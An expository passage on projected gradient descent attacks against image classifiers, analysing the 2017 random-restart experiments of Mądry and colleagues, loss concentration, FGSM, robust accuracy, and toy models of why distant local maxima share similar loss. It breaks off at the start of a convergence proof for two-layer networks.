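# Local maxima and similar loss values in gradient attacks on image classifiers

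## What a gradient attack searches for inside a perturbation ball

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary pictures, but researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network return the wrong label. A gradient attack is a common way to look for such a change. It computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and then changes the pixels to increase the loss.

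Where this search ends depends on where it starts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it with projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss, and the team concluded that gradient methods work for this search in practice. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) described projected gradient descent as the most popular method of testing robustness. Judging the 2017 conclusion requires knowing what the attack maximises and how that quantity relates to a wrong label.

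### Classifier, loss and ball

Most of the experiments use two small datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so one image is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

For either dataset the network turns these numbers into ten scores, one per class, known as logits. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$:

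$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Croce and Hein start with an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly and a distance limit ε. They call another image an adversarial example for $x$ if the network assigns it a different class, it lies within distance ε of $x$, and all its pixel values are in the valid range from 0 to 1. The perturbation ball is the set of all changes to $x$ that are no larger than ε.

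The shape of the perturbation ball depends on how one measures distance. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so with a limit of 0.3 the attacker may change every pixel at once by up to 0.3. This makes the l-infinity ball a box with flat sides and corners. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the l2 ball is round. An l2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

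Most of the work discussed here uses the box, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 (eight of the 256 brightness levels, about 0.031) on CIFAR-10. The MNIST box is larger than ε = 0.3 suggests. Its corners lie at an l2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the centre, while *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median l2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. People can still read the digits because the change is spread thinly over the whole picture. At ε = 0.5 the problem stops making sense, since the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey.

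### The inner maximisation

For one image $x$ with true class $y$, and a network whose weights θ stay fixed, the attacker faces the problem

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $S$ is the perturbation ball and δ is the change to the image. This is the inner maximisation. The name comes from its place inside a larger problem, which Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of their paper:

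$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right).$$

The outer problem is to find weights that keep the average worst-case loss low. In practice, adversarial training attempts to solve the inner and outer problems together. At each training step, the trainer attacks the current network on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

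The loss is not concave in the pixels. If it were, its surface would be a single dome and any climb would end at the top, which would make the inner problem easy. Even a linear classifier, whose logits are straight-line functions of the pixels, can have a non-concave loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one pixel and three classes. Moving the pixel to the right brings one wrong class closer to winning, but the pixel reaches the edge of the allowed range before that class wins. Moving it to the left makes the other wrong class win before the edge. The loss is valley-shaped, with a peak at each end of the range, so an attack that starts on the right-hand slope finishes at the right-hand peak, where the classifier is still correct. Both ends are local maxima, points in the ball whose loss no small allowed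 change can raise.

With a linear classifier, the loss is convex in the input, so its highest value in the box is at a corner. A box over 784 pixels has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236. Most units in a deep network are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit that switches on or off within the box creates a crease in the loss surface, and local maxima can lie on these creases as well as at the corners.

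Carlini and colleagues say that the exact worst-case loss can be computed in theory but is usually intractable in practice. Random sampling is no substitute because it is likely to miss rare failures. In their illustration, a system that fails once in a billion random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million trials. A gradient attack can at least use the gradient to find a direction that increases the loss.

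### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, climbs the loss in small steps. In the l-infinity version one run goes like this:

1. Pick a random point in the perturbation ball around the image.
2. Run the network on that point and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel alone grew brighter.
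3. Keep only the sign of each number, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the ball: any pixel that is now more than ε away from its original value goes back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip any pixel below 0 or above 1 to the nearest valid value, then return to the second step.

As a formula, with Π for the projection and $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps,

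$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right).$$

Since the loss goes up, the method is really an ascent, as Gowal and colleagues remark in a footnote before keeping the usual acronym.

An MNIST pixel with an original value of 0.60 can take any value from 0.30 to 0.90 when ε = 0.3. In this example, the random start puts the pixel at 0.75, and the step is 0.1, ten times the usual size, so that fewer steps are needed.

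| Step | Value before | Gradient | Value after the move | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | +0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.85 | +1.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | −0.004 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first two gradients differ by a factor of 65 but change the pixel by the same amount, because the attack uses only the sign. The sign flips in the third step because the other 783 pixels have also changed, and brightening this one no longer raises the loss. Clipping matters mostly for the black background. The perturbation ball lets a background pixel with an original value of 0 range from −0.3 to 0.3, but brightness can't be negative, so when a step would take the pixel from 0.05 to −0.05, the attack sets it to 0.

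Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 in total, while the box is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge cannot reach the opposite edge. On CIFAR-10, where they measured pixels from 0 to 255, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8. For l2 balls, the attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and projects by shrinking the whole change until its length is ε. In both versions, a fixed step size can make the attack jump back and forth around a local maximum. Croce and Hein point out that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. The end of a run is therefore best treated as a point close to a local maximum.

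PGD grew out of a cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single step of the full size:

$$x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The reasoning behind this step comes from linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Each pixel contributes little, but there are hundreds of them and their contributions all have the same sign. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this single step reaches exactly the worst point in the box. On MNIST 3s and 7s, a step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression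 classifier from 1.6% to 99%.

On a deep network the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the surface a distance ε away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed, and credits the iterated version with better results. The gap can be enormous, as the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured for one CIFAR-10 architecture at ε = 8/255 show:

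| Training images | Accuracy, no attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. It had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces, and it misclassified every test image perturbed with PGD.

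### Loss and misclassification with ten classes

PGD raises the loss, but the attacker wants a wrong label, which a higher loss does not guarantee. If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class has a probability above one half. No other class can match that, so the label must be right. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives a short proof of this. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) means that the true class has a probability below one tenth. The other nine classes then share more than nine tenths, so at least one of them is more probable than the true class and the label must be wrong.

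When the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30, the label depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example that works for any number of classes. With ten classes, suppose the true class has a probability of 0.11 at one point in the ball and each of the others has about 0.099. The loss is 2.21 and the label is right. At a second point, the true class has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51, so the loss is only 0.71 but the label is wrong. An attack that ranks points by cross-entropy selects the first point and discards the second, which is the adversarial example. Gowal and colleagues check the label after every step in their version of the algorithm, which keeps any adversarial example the climb reaches but does not direct the climb towards one. Another remedy is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true logit,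 which is positive whenever the label is wrong.

The mismatch also affects comparisons between networks. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that a classifier with no adversarial examples can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one that fails on nearly every input. Their proof allows arbitrary score functions, so it shows that this can happen, not that it is typical. However, they also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which their estimates of the two measures gave opposite rankings.

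### Restarts and robust accuracy

A restart is one full run of the attack from a new random point in the ball. Each local maximum has a basin, the set of starting points from which the attack reaches it. If the basins that lead to an adversarial example fill a share $q$ of the ball, then $N$ independent restarts find at least one with probability $1 - (1-q)^N$. In the one-pixel example above, $q$ is one half, and two restarts succeed 75% of the time. If $q$ were 1%, a hundred restarts would succeed 63% of the time.

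Gowal and colleagues also drew a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found it in 96.16% of cases, and in 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. PGD can also miss adversarial examples on real networks. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, one run of 40 steps left an accuracy of 93.2%, and 20 restarts lowered it to 90.4%, or about 280 more errors on the 10,000 test digits. With 100 steps, the accuracies were 91.8% and 89.3%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks gain from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

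When an attack is restarted several times on an image, only the most successful run counts. A classifier is robust on an image only if it gets every point in the ball right, so one adversarial example shows that it is not robust there, even if every other run failed. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to take the worst result for each image over all attacks before averaging over images. They also mention that earlier work found at least ten random starts effective.

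Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under attack. Its true value is the accuracy under the best possible attack, so an actual attack can overestimate it but never underestimate it. A successful run proves that the image is vulnerable, but if all runs fail, there may still be an adversarial example in a basin that none of them entered. Croce and Hein ran a combination of four attacks on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that the ball contains no adversarial example, which exact solvers can provide only for fairly small networks.

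## The restart experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers before 2017 expected the inner maximisation to be intractable because the loss is not concave in the pixels. Two groups working on the min-max form of adversarial training in 2015 therefore linearised the loss around the original image, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues instead studied the full problem, running PGD from many starting points and recording where it ended.

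Both experiments used images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, and each run of the attack started at a point drawn uniformly from the l-infinity ball around an image. The first experiment consisted of 20 runs per image, with the loss plotted at every step. The second used five images from each dataset, with 100,000 runs around each image. Every run continued until the loss stopped rising, and the final losses were plotted as a histogram. Both experiments included naturally trained networks, which had seen only ordinary images, and adversarially trained ones.

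The networks were small by later standards. The main MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 small filters that slide across the picture, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a residual network and a version of it with layers ten times wider.

### Loss curves and final losses

In the 20-run experiment, the loss rose similarly from every start and levelled off after a few steps. The curves for the same image stayed close together, especially on CIFAR-10, and ended at similar values.

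Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, found a similar plateau on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format. He attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network with 20 steps of PGD and averaged the loss at each step. The average levelled off before the last step and ended at 0.388 and 0.440 on two adversarially trained networks. The study deserves little weight here because it covers one small architecture, and its loss curves use a single random start per image, so they cannot show whether restarts agree. Durgule also argues that the average loss is a poor guide to robustness, because the two networks had accuracies of 8% and 68% at ε = 0.2. However, he measured those losses at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies were 73% and 75%, so one would expect similar losses.

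The histograms of Mądry and colleagues are the main evidence for loss concentration. For each image, the final losses of the 100,000 restarts fell in a narrow range, with no outliers. As expected, the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The fact that they stayed low across all 100,000 restarts is more informative, because training used only one random start each time an image came up, and the network could in principle have learned to resist only the maxima that those runs reached.

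The number of restarts limits how common better maxima can be. If the basins leading to a clearly higher loss fill more than 0.003% of the ball around an image, the chance that all 100,000 restarts miss them is below 5%. So for these ten images, any much better maxima probably have basins that together fill less than that share. This is a weaker limit than it sounds, because volumes shrink quickly in high dimensions. A box that covers 98% of the range of each of the 784 MNIST pixels contains only about one part in 7.6 million of the ball's volume.

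Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and claimed only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports the stronger claim that the many maxima are similar to the global maximum. The restarts can't establish this because they compare only maxima that PGD found.

Five images per dataset is also a small sample. If one image in ten had widely spread losses, five randomly chosen images would all have concentrated losses 59% of the time. Even if 45% of images had widely spread losses, this would happen about 5% of the time. Each histogram describes a single image, so the result doesn't mean that different images have similar worst-case losses.

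The paper contains no standard deviation, range or percentile for the histograms, so readers have to judge the width by eye. How much the width matters depends on where the losses lie. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 always means a wrong label, so a spread of one unit around a loss of 10 makes no difference to the attacker. Around a loss of 1.5, the same spread can include both failed and successful runs. Adversarial training lowers the losses, so a small spread is more likely to matter on the networks it produces. This is consistent with the extra errors that 20 restarts found on the adversarially trained MNIST network.

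Restarts also help attacks on newer architectures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports attacks with three random starts per input on vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and on variants of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and COCO, the success rate with restarts was higher than the average over single runs, so some runs must have failed on images where others succeeded. The losses of those runs could have been close together or far apart, as long as they fell on both sides of the point where the label changes.

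### Whether a plateau is a local maximum

Mądry and colleagues treated the end of each run as a local maximum because the loss had stopped rising. But the loss can also stop rising because the fixed step size makes the attack jump back and forth, or because the attack has reached a nearly flat region.

A more direct test uses the gradient at the end point. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It is the largest increase in loss that a linear approximation at the end point predicts for any move within the ball. For the l-infinity ball without clipping, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) gives a closed form, which one can write as a sum over pixels:

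$$c = \sum_i \left( \varepsilon |g_i| - \delta_i g_i \right),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change the attack has made to it. Take a pixel with a gradient of 2 that the attack has raised by 0.25, with ε = 0.3. It could still rise by 0.05, so it contributes 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the sum. A pixel contributes nothing if its gradient is zero or if it has already moved as far as it can in the direction of the gradient.

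At a local maximum where the loss is differentiable, $c$ must be zero, so a clearly positive value means the attack stopped too early. A value of zero does not prove that the point is a maximum, because the gradient also vanishes at minima and saddle points. A flat loss curve does not show whether $c$ is positive or zero.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, found that later attacks often stop too early. They tested Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Both are components of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of attacks. They ran each attack for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, and recorded when it reached its best value.

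That point varied from image to image and often came after AutoAttack's default limit. Liang and colleagues say that even their longer limits may have been too short. Their histograms show when the attack reached its best value but not how much it gained by continuing. Many of the late improvements may have been tiny, so the result is compatible with a loss that plateaus quickly.

### Distances and angles between end points

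The restarts would have similar losses if they all reached the same point. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues measured the l2 distance and the angle between every pair of maxima. The distances were close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, and the angles were close to 90 degrees. They did not report the measured values, but the expected distance is easy to calculate.

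Let one pixel's change be uniform between −ε and ε. Its variance is ε²/3. The difference between two independent changes has twice that variance, and its average is zero, so the average squared difference is 2ε²/3. Adding this up over $d$ pixel values and taking the square root gives a typical distance of

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{2d}{3}}.$$

Two random corners of the box are further apart. On average, they match at half the pixels and differ by 2ε at the rest, so the mean squared difference per pixel is 2ε² and the distance is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$. The table gives the values on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, ignoring clipping.

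| Pair of points | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Two uniform random points | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Two random corners | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| Two opposite corners | 16.8 | 3.5 |

Because the images have so many pixels, these distances barely vary from pair to pair. The standard deviation for two uniform points is about 2% of the distance on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10. The angle between two random changes to the original image is also nearly always close to 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2 degrees on MNIST and 1 degree on CIFAR-10. The end points of PGD resemble random points in both distance and angle.

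Taken literally, the two results also imply that many pixels ended inside their allowed range, so the end points are not corners. Two changes of equal length that are at right angles and 6.9 apart must each have a length of 6.9/√2, or about 4.8. This is the typical length of a uniform random change on MNIST, whereas a corner lies 8.4 from the centre.

One reason the end points are far apart could be that some pixels have no effect on the loss. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues report that their adversarially trained MNIST network learned to use only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three passes on a pixel's brightness only above some threshold, so small changes to a dark enough pixel do nothing. The gradient there is zero, and PGD leaves the pixel at its random starting value. Two end points can then be far apart even if the attack made the same changes to every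 pixel that affects the loss. So distance alone can't show that two end points are different maxima.

Clipping complicates the comparison on MNIST as well. Black pixels can only become brighter, so for a completely black image the typical distance between two random points falls from 6.9 to 3.8 and the angle from 90 to 68 degrees. Real digits consist mostly of black and white pixels, so their values would be closer to the lower figures. The team did not say whether their comparison allowed for this. On CIFAR-10 the box is much smaller and clipping affects fewer pixels.

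### The loss along the line between two maxima

The stronger evidence for distinct maxima comes from the loss between them. Mądry and colleagues followed the straight line from one end point $x_1$ to another, $x_2$, through the points

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_1 + t\,x_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The loss was convex along this line, highest at the two ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. If the end points had differed only in pixels that don't affect the loss, the loss would have been the same all along the line.

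The loss may drop partly because the perturbation is smaller between the two maxima. If the two perturbations have equal length and are at right angles, the midpoint is 71% as far from the original image as the ends are. A curved path of high loss may also still connect the two maxima, even though the loss drops along the straight line.

Even at its lowest point, the loss on the line was considerably higher than at a random point in the ball. Random points are as far apart as the end points and also nearly at right angles to each other, so distances and angles would not have revealed this difference. The end points share some property that raises the loss, and averaging their pixel values does not remove it.

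Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, ran a related test on much larger images, using a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and 25 pictures of Egyptian cats. They ran PGD twice from different random starts, with 40 steps each time, and kept pairs whose end points both fooled the classifier. They tested 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair. All of these points fooled the classifier for l-infinity and l2 balls, and 97.6% did for l1 balls, which limit the sum of the absolute changes.

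They also joined each pair with a quadratic Bézier curve, whose shape depends on one movable control point, and adjusted the control point by gradient steps to keep the loss high along the whole curve. Every tested ImageNet point on these curves fooled the classifier, as did at least 99.9% of the points in the corresponding CIFAR-10 test. Kim and colleagues stress the advantage of curves over straight lines, but for a single image the straight line was already enough. The advantage was large only when the two end points came from different images and each point on the path had to fool the classifier on both. About 12% to 37% of points on the straight line did so, compared with nearly all points on the curve.

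This result agrees with the high loss that the 2017 team found between maxima. It doesn't test the drop in the middle, because the loss at a point can fall a lot while the classifier still mislabels it. The two classifiers also had no adversarial training, so they were easy to fool.

Connections of this kind may be common in neural networks. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) report that different images with similar predictions are generally connected by a path on which the prediction stays similar. The path is nearly straight in trained networks. They conjecture that the connections are a geometric effect of high-dimensional spaces and exist even before training.

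### Perturbations that point away from the original gradient

Some of the perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Near that image, a change δ alters the loss by approximately

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x).$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the linear approximation predicts that the change will lower the loss. PGD still ended at such points with a high loss, because the gradient changed along the way. FGSM could not have reached them, because the inner product of its step with the original gradient is never negative.

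The team also found that larger perturbations correlated less with the original gradient. They presented this as evidence against a recent account by Tramèr and co-authors, in which adversarial examples fill a subspace of directions around an image. In their view, that work had concentrated on the region close to the image, where the loss is nearly linear. They did not report how many of their maxima had negative inner products, so although such perturbations exist, it is unclear whether they are typical.

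A separate set of plots shows how far from an image its gradient remains reliable. For five CIFAR-10 images, the team followed the loss from the original image towards an FGSM example and towards five PGD examples from different random starts. Each PGD run took 100 steps of 0.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, enough to cross a pixel's 16-level range almost twice. The loss sometimes rose faster towards the FGSM example close to the original image, but near the edge of the ball it was always higher towards the PGD examples.

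### How varied the restarts were

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that no first-order attack would find much better maxima than PGD. But their restarts differed only in the starting point, and a network may respond in almost the same way to points that are far apart.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured how much random restarts differ in the logits of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With uniform random starts around an image, the average distance between the ten logits of two starts was 0.38. After two steps of PGD it was 0.43, so the runs had hardly separated. They then chose each start by drawing a random weight for each logit and taking two gradient steps that raised the weighted sum of the logits. This pushed different restarts towards different outputs, and the average distance grew to 6.41.

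The more varied starts made the attack only slightly stronger. With 20 restarts and the same amount of computation, they lowered the measured accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. On the MNIST network, accuracy fell from 90.31% to 90.21%, a difference not much larger than the variation between trials. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the attack improved less on the MNIST network because that network is closer to linear, so variety in the pixels carries over better to the logits. Uniform starts are less varied, but on these two networks this made the attack miss only a few more adversarial examples.

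The optimiser and the loss also affect where runs end. Gowal and colleagues tuned the optimiser, step size and loss of ordinary PGD and lowered the accuracy of the 2017 MNIST network to 88.21%, about one percentage point below the strongest PGD result in the original paper. Liang and colleagues compared the perturbations and found that whether an attack changes many pixels slightly or a few pixels a lot depends on the combination of loss, distance measure and solver. They recommend combining attacks that produce different patterns when measuring robust accuracy.

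*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) compares the effects of random starts and the attack's own movement more directly. Its attack, ACG, combines each new gradient with earlier search directions. Five restarts of 100 steps had almost the same success rate as one run of 500 steps without random restarts, which suggests that ACG gets its variety from the direction of its steps. By contrast, the paper describes PGD-type attacks as tending to move towards the same local optimum. This description is about successive steps within a run, which keep pushing towards an optimum outside the ball. Runs from different starts can each do this and still finish far apart, so the description is consistent with the widely separated end points found in 2017.

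## Why many distinct maxima can have nearly equal loss

The 2017 restarts ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, and the loss dropped along the straight line between them. Several kinds of loss surface can produce this pattern, including some where every restart comes close to the true maximum loss and others where every restart falls far below it.

### A linear loss and its free pixels

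The simplest candidate is a loss that is exactly linear in the change δ. Each pixel $i$ then has a fixed weight $w_i$, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel grows brighter:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \sum_i w_i \delta_i.$$

The maximum over the l-infinity ball is the corner that FGSM reaches in one step, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, and the gain over the original loss is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

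The sum of the absolute weights is the l1 norm of $w$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the l-infinity ball as dual to this norm. This means that when the limit is on the largest change to any single pixel, the gain depends on the sum of the absolute weights of all the pixels.

Suppose the loss is linear in three pixels, with weights 2, −1 and 0, and ε = 0.3. The attacker raises the first pixel by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.3, which increases the loss by 0.9. The third pixel is free, meaning its value doesn't affect the loss. With $k$ free pixels, the maximum is a $k$-dimensional face of the box, and every point on it has the same loss. PGD never moves the free pixels, so restarts that give them different starting values reach the same loss at different end points.

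These end points can be almost as far apart as random points. If 90% of the MNIST pixels were free, the typical distance at ε = 0.3 would be 6.5, compared with 6.9 for two random points in the box. The angles fit less well. The other 10% of the pixels agree in every run, which pulls the perturbations towards each other and lowers the typical angle to about 76 degrees. For an angle within two degrees of 90, about 99% of the pixels would have to be free, leaving only about nine that affect the loss. (All these figures ignore clipping.)

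The drop in loss that Mądry and colleagues found between the maxima is a bigger problem for a linear explanation, because a linear loss can never be lower in the middle of a line than at both ends. The drop requires curvature, although free pixels may account for some of the distance between end points.

A training experiment suggests that pixels left inside their allowed range contribute little. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) moved every pixel of each PGD perturbation to an end of its range before training on it. The resulting CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, a difference within the variation between training runs. This would be expected if changing most of the pixels left inside their range had little or no effect on the loss.

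### A toy model with 784 independent pixels

Adding curvature to each pixel produces many separate maxima. The following model is only an illustration and does not describe any trained network. It has 784 pixels, as many as an MNIST image. The attacker can change each one by anything from −1 to 1, and the loss is

$$F(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{784} \left( \delta_i^2 + 0.1\,\delta_i \right).$$

Each pixel's contribution to the loss is lowest at −0.05 and rises on either side. PGD therefore pushes a pixel that starts above −0.05 to +1, where it contributes 1.1, and one that starts below −0.05 to −1, where it contributes 0.9. For a uniform random start, the chances of these two outcomes are 52.5% and 47.5%. Every corner of the box is a local maximum, so there are 2^784 local maxima.

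The final loss of a restart is the sum of 784 independent terms that average 1.005 each, so it averages about 788. Its standard deviation is only 2.8 because high and low terms largely cancel.

| Point in the toy model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Random point in the box | 261 |
| Midpoint between two end points | 397 |
| Typical restart | 788 |
| Best of 100,000 restarts | about 800 |
| Global maximum | 862.4 |

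Two restarts disagree at just under half of the pixels, so their end points are about 39.5 apart and nearly orthogonal. Along the line between them, the pixels that agree stay fixed, while the others cross the valley of lower loss between −1 and +1. The loss is therefore convex along the line and falls by half at the midpoint, but it stays well above the loss of a random point. In the model, some perturbations even point away from the original gradient. That gradient is 0.1 at every pixel, so its inner product with the perturbation is negative when more pixels end at −1 than at +1, which happens in about 8% of restarts.

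The model thus reproduces the main 2017 observations, although no restart comes near the global maximum. That maximum, reached by raising every pixel by 1, has a loss of 862.4, more than 26 standard deviations above the average restart. A random start reaches it with probability 0.525^784, or about 10^-219. A histogram of 100,000 restarts would be narrow and free of outliers, yet every restart would fall short of the maximum by about 7% or more. Loss concentration alone is therefore not evidence that the losses are nearly optimal.

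Adding pixels makes the histogram narrower relative to the average loss, which makes the attack look more reliable without improving it. The average loss grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. With 3,072 pixels, as in CIFAR-10, the standard deviation falls from 0.35% to 0.18% of the average, while a typical restart still falls 8.6% short of the maximum. A larger linear term increases the shortfall. With 0.5δ instead of 0.1δ, the 784-pixel model has an average final loss of 882 and a standard deviation of 13.6, or 1.5% of the average. The global maximum is 1,176, so a typical restart falls 25% short.

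In this model, FGSM moves every pixel from the original image to +1 and reaches the global maximum in a single step, but only because of the particular formula used. If $0.2\,\delta^3 - 0.1\,\delta$ replaces the linear term, the two ends of each valley keep their values of 1.1 and 0.9, but the gradient at the original image changes sign. FGSM then reaches the corner with the lowest loss, 705.6, while the losses from the restarts still cluster tightly around 780.

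The model's least realistic feature is that its pixels are independent, so an attacker could find the global maximum by trying both ends of each pixel's allowed range in turn, which takes at most 1,568 evaluations of the loss. In a network, the pixels feed into shared units, so the best value for one pixel depends on the values of the others.

Dependence between pixels can also widen the histogram. Suppose the 784 pixels form eight blocks of 98, and all pixels in a block always have the same value. The standard deviation then rises from 2.8 to about 28. Restarts would reliably find the global maximum, reaching it nearly 600 times in 100,000, because the attack makes only eight independent choices. A narrow histogram can occur either because an attack made hundreds of independent choices that averaged out or because it followed the same path every time.

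The distances in the toy model are also too large. All its end points are corners, which are √3 times as far apart as random points (39.5 against 22.9), whereas the distances measured in 2017 were close to those between random points. If only 10% of the pixels follow the toy formula and the rest are free, the distance between end points falls to 25, while the loss still drops by half midway between them. A mixture of the two kinds of pixels fits the 2017 measurements better than either kind alone.

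### Strong and weak pixels

The linear loss and the toy model are two extremes. Let one pixel contribute $w\delta + c\delta^2$ to the loss, where $c$ is positive and $\delta$ runs from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The lowest point is at $-w/(2c)$. A pixel is strong if $|w|$ is at least $2c\varepsilon$. The lowest point is then not inside the range, so the slope has the same sign across it and every restart sends the pixel to the same end.

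If $|w|$ is smaller than $2c\varepsilon$, the pixel is weak and different restarts can send it to different ends. The wrong end lowers the loss by $2|w|\varepsilon$, which is less than $4c\varepsilon^2$. So restarts differ only at pixels where the choice of end has relatively little effect on the loss.

All the pixels in the toy model are weak, and the small gains missed on them add up to a large shortfall. If the loss came mostly from strong pixels, every restart would achieve most of the attainable gain, and nearly equal losses would also be nearly optimal. The size of the linear part of the loss relative to its curvature inside the ball therefore matters. Theorists have studied this in networks with random weights, and others have measured it in trained networks.

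### A convergence proof for random two-layer networks

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that gradient ascent finds a local maximum on a simple kind of network. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, and its single output is

$$f(x+\delta) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \sigma\!\left(w_r \cdot (x+\delta)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \ln(1+e^z).$$

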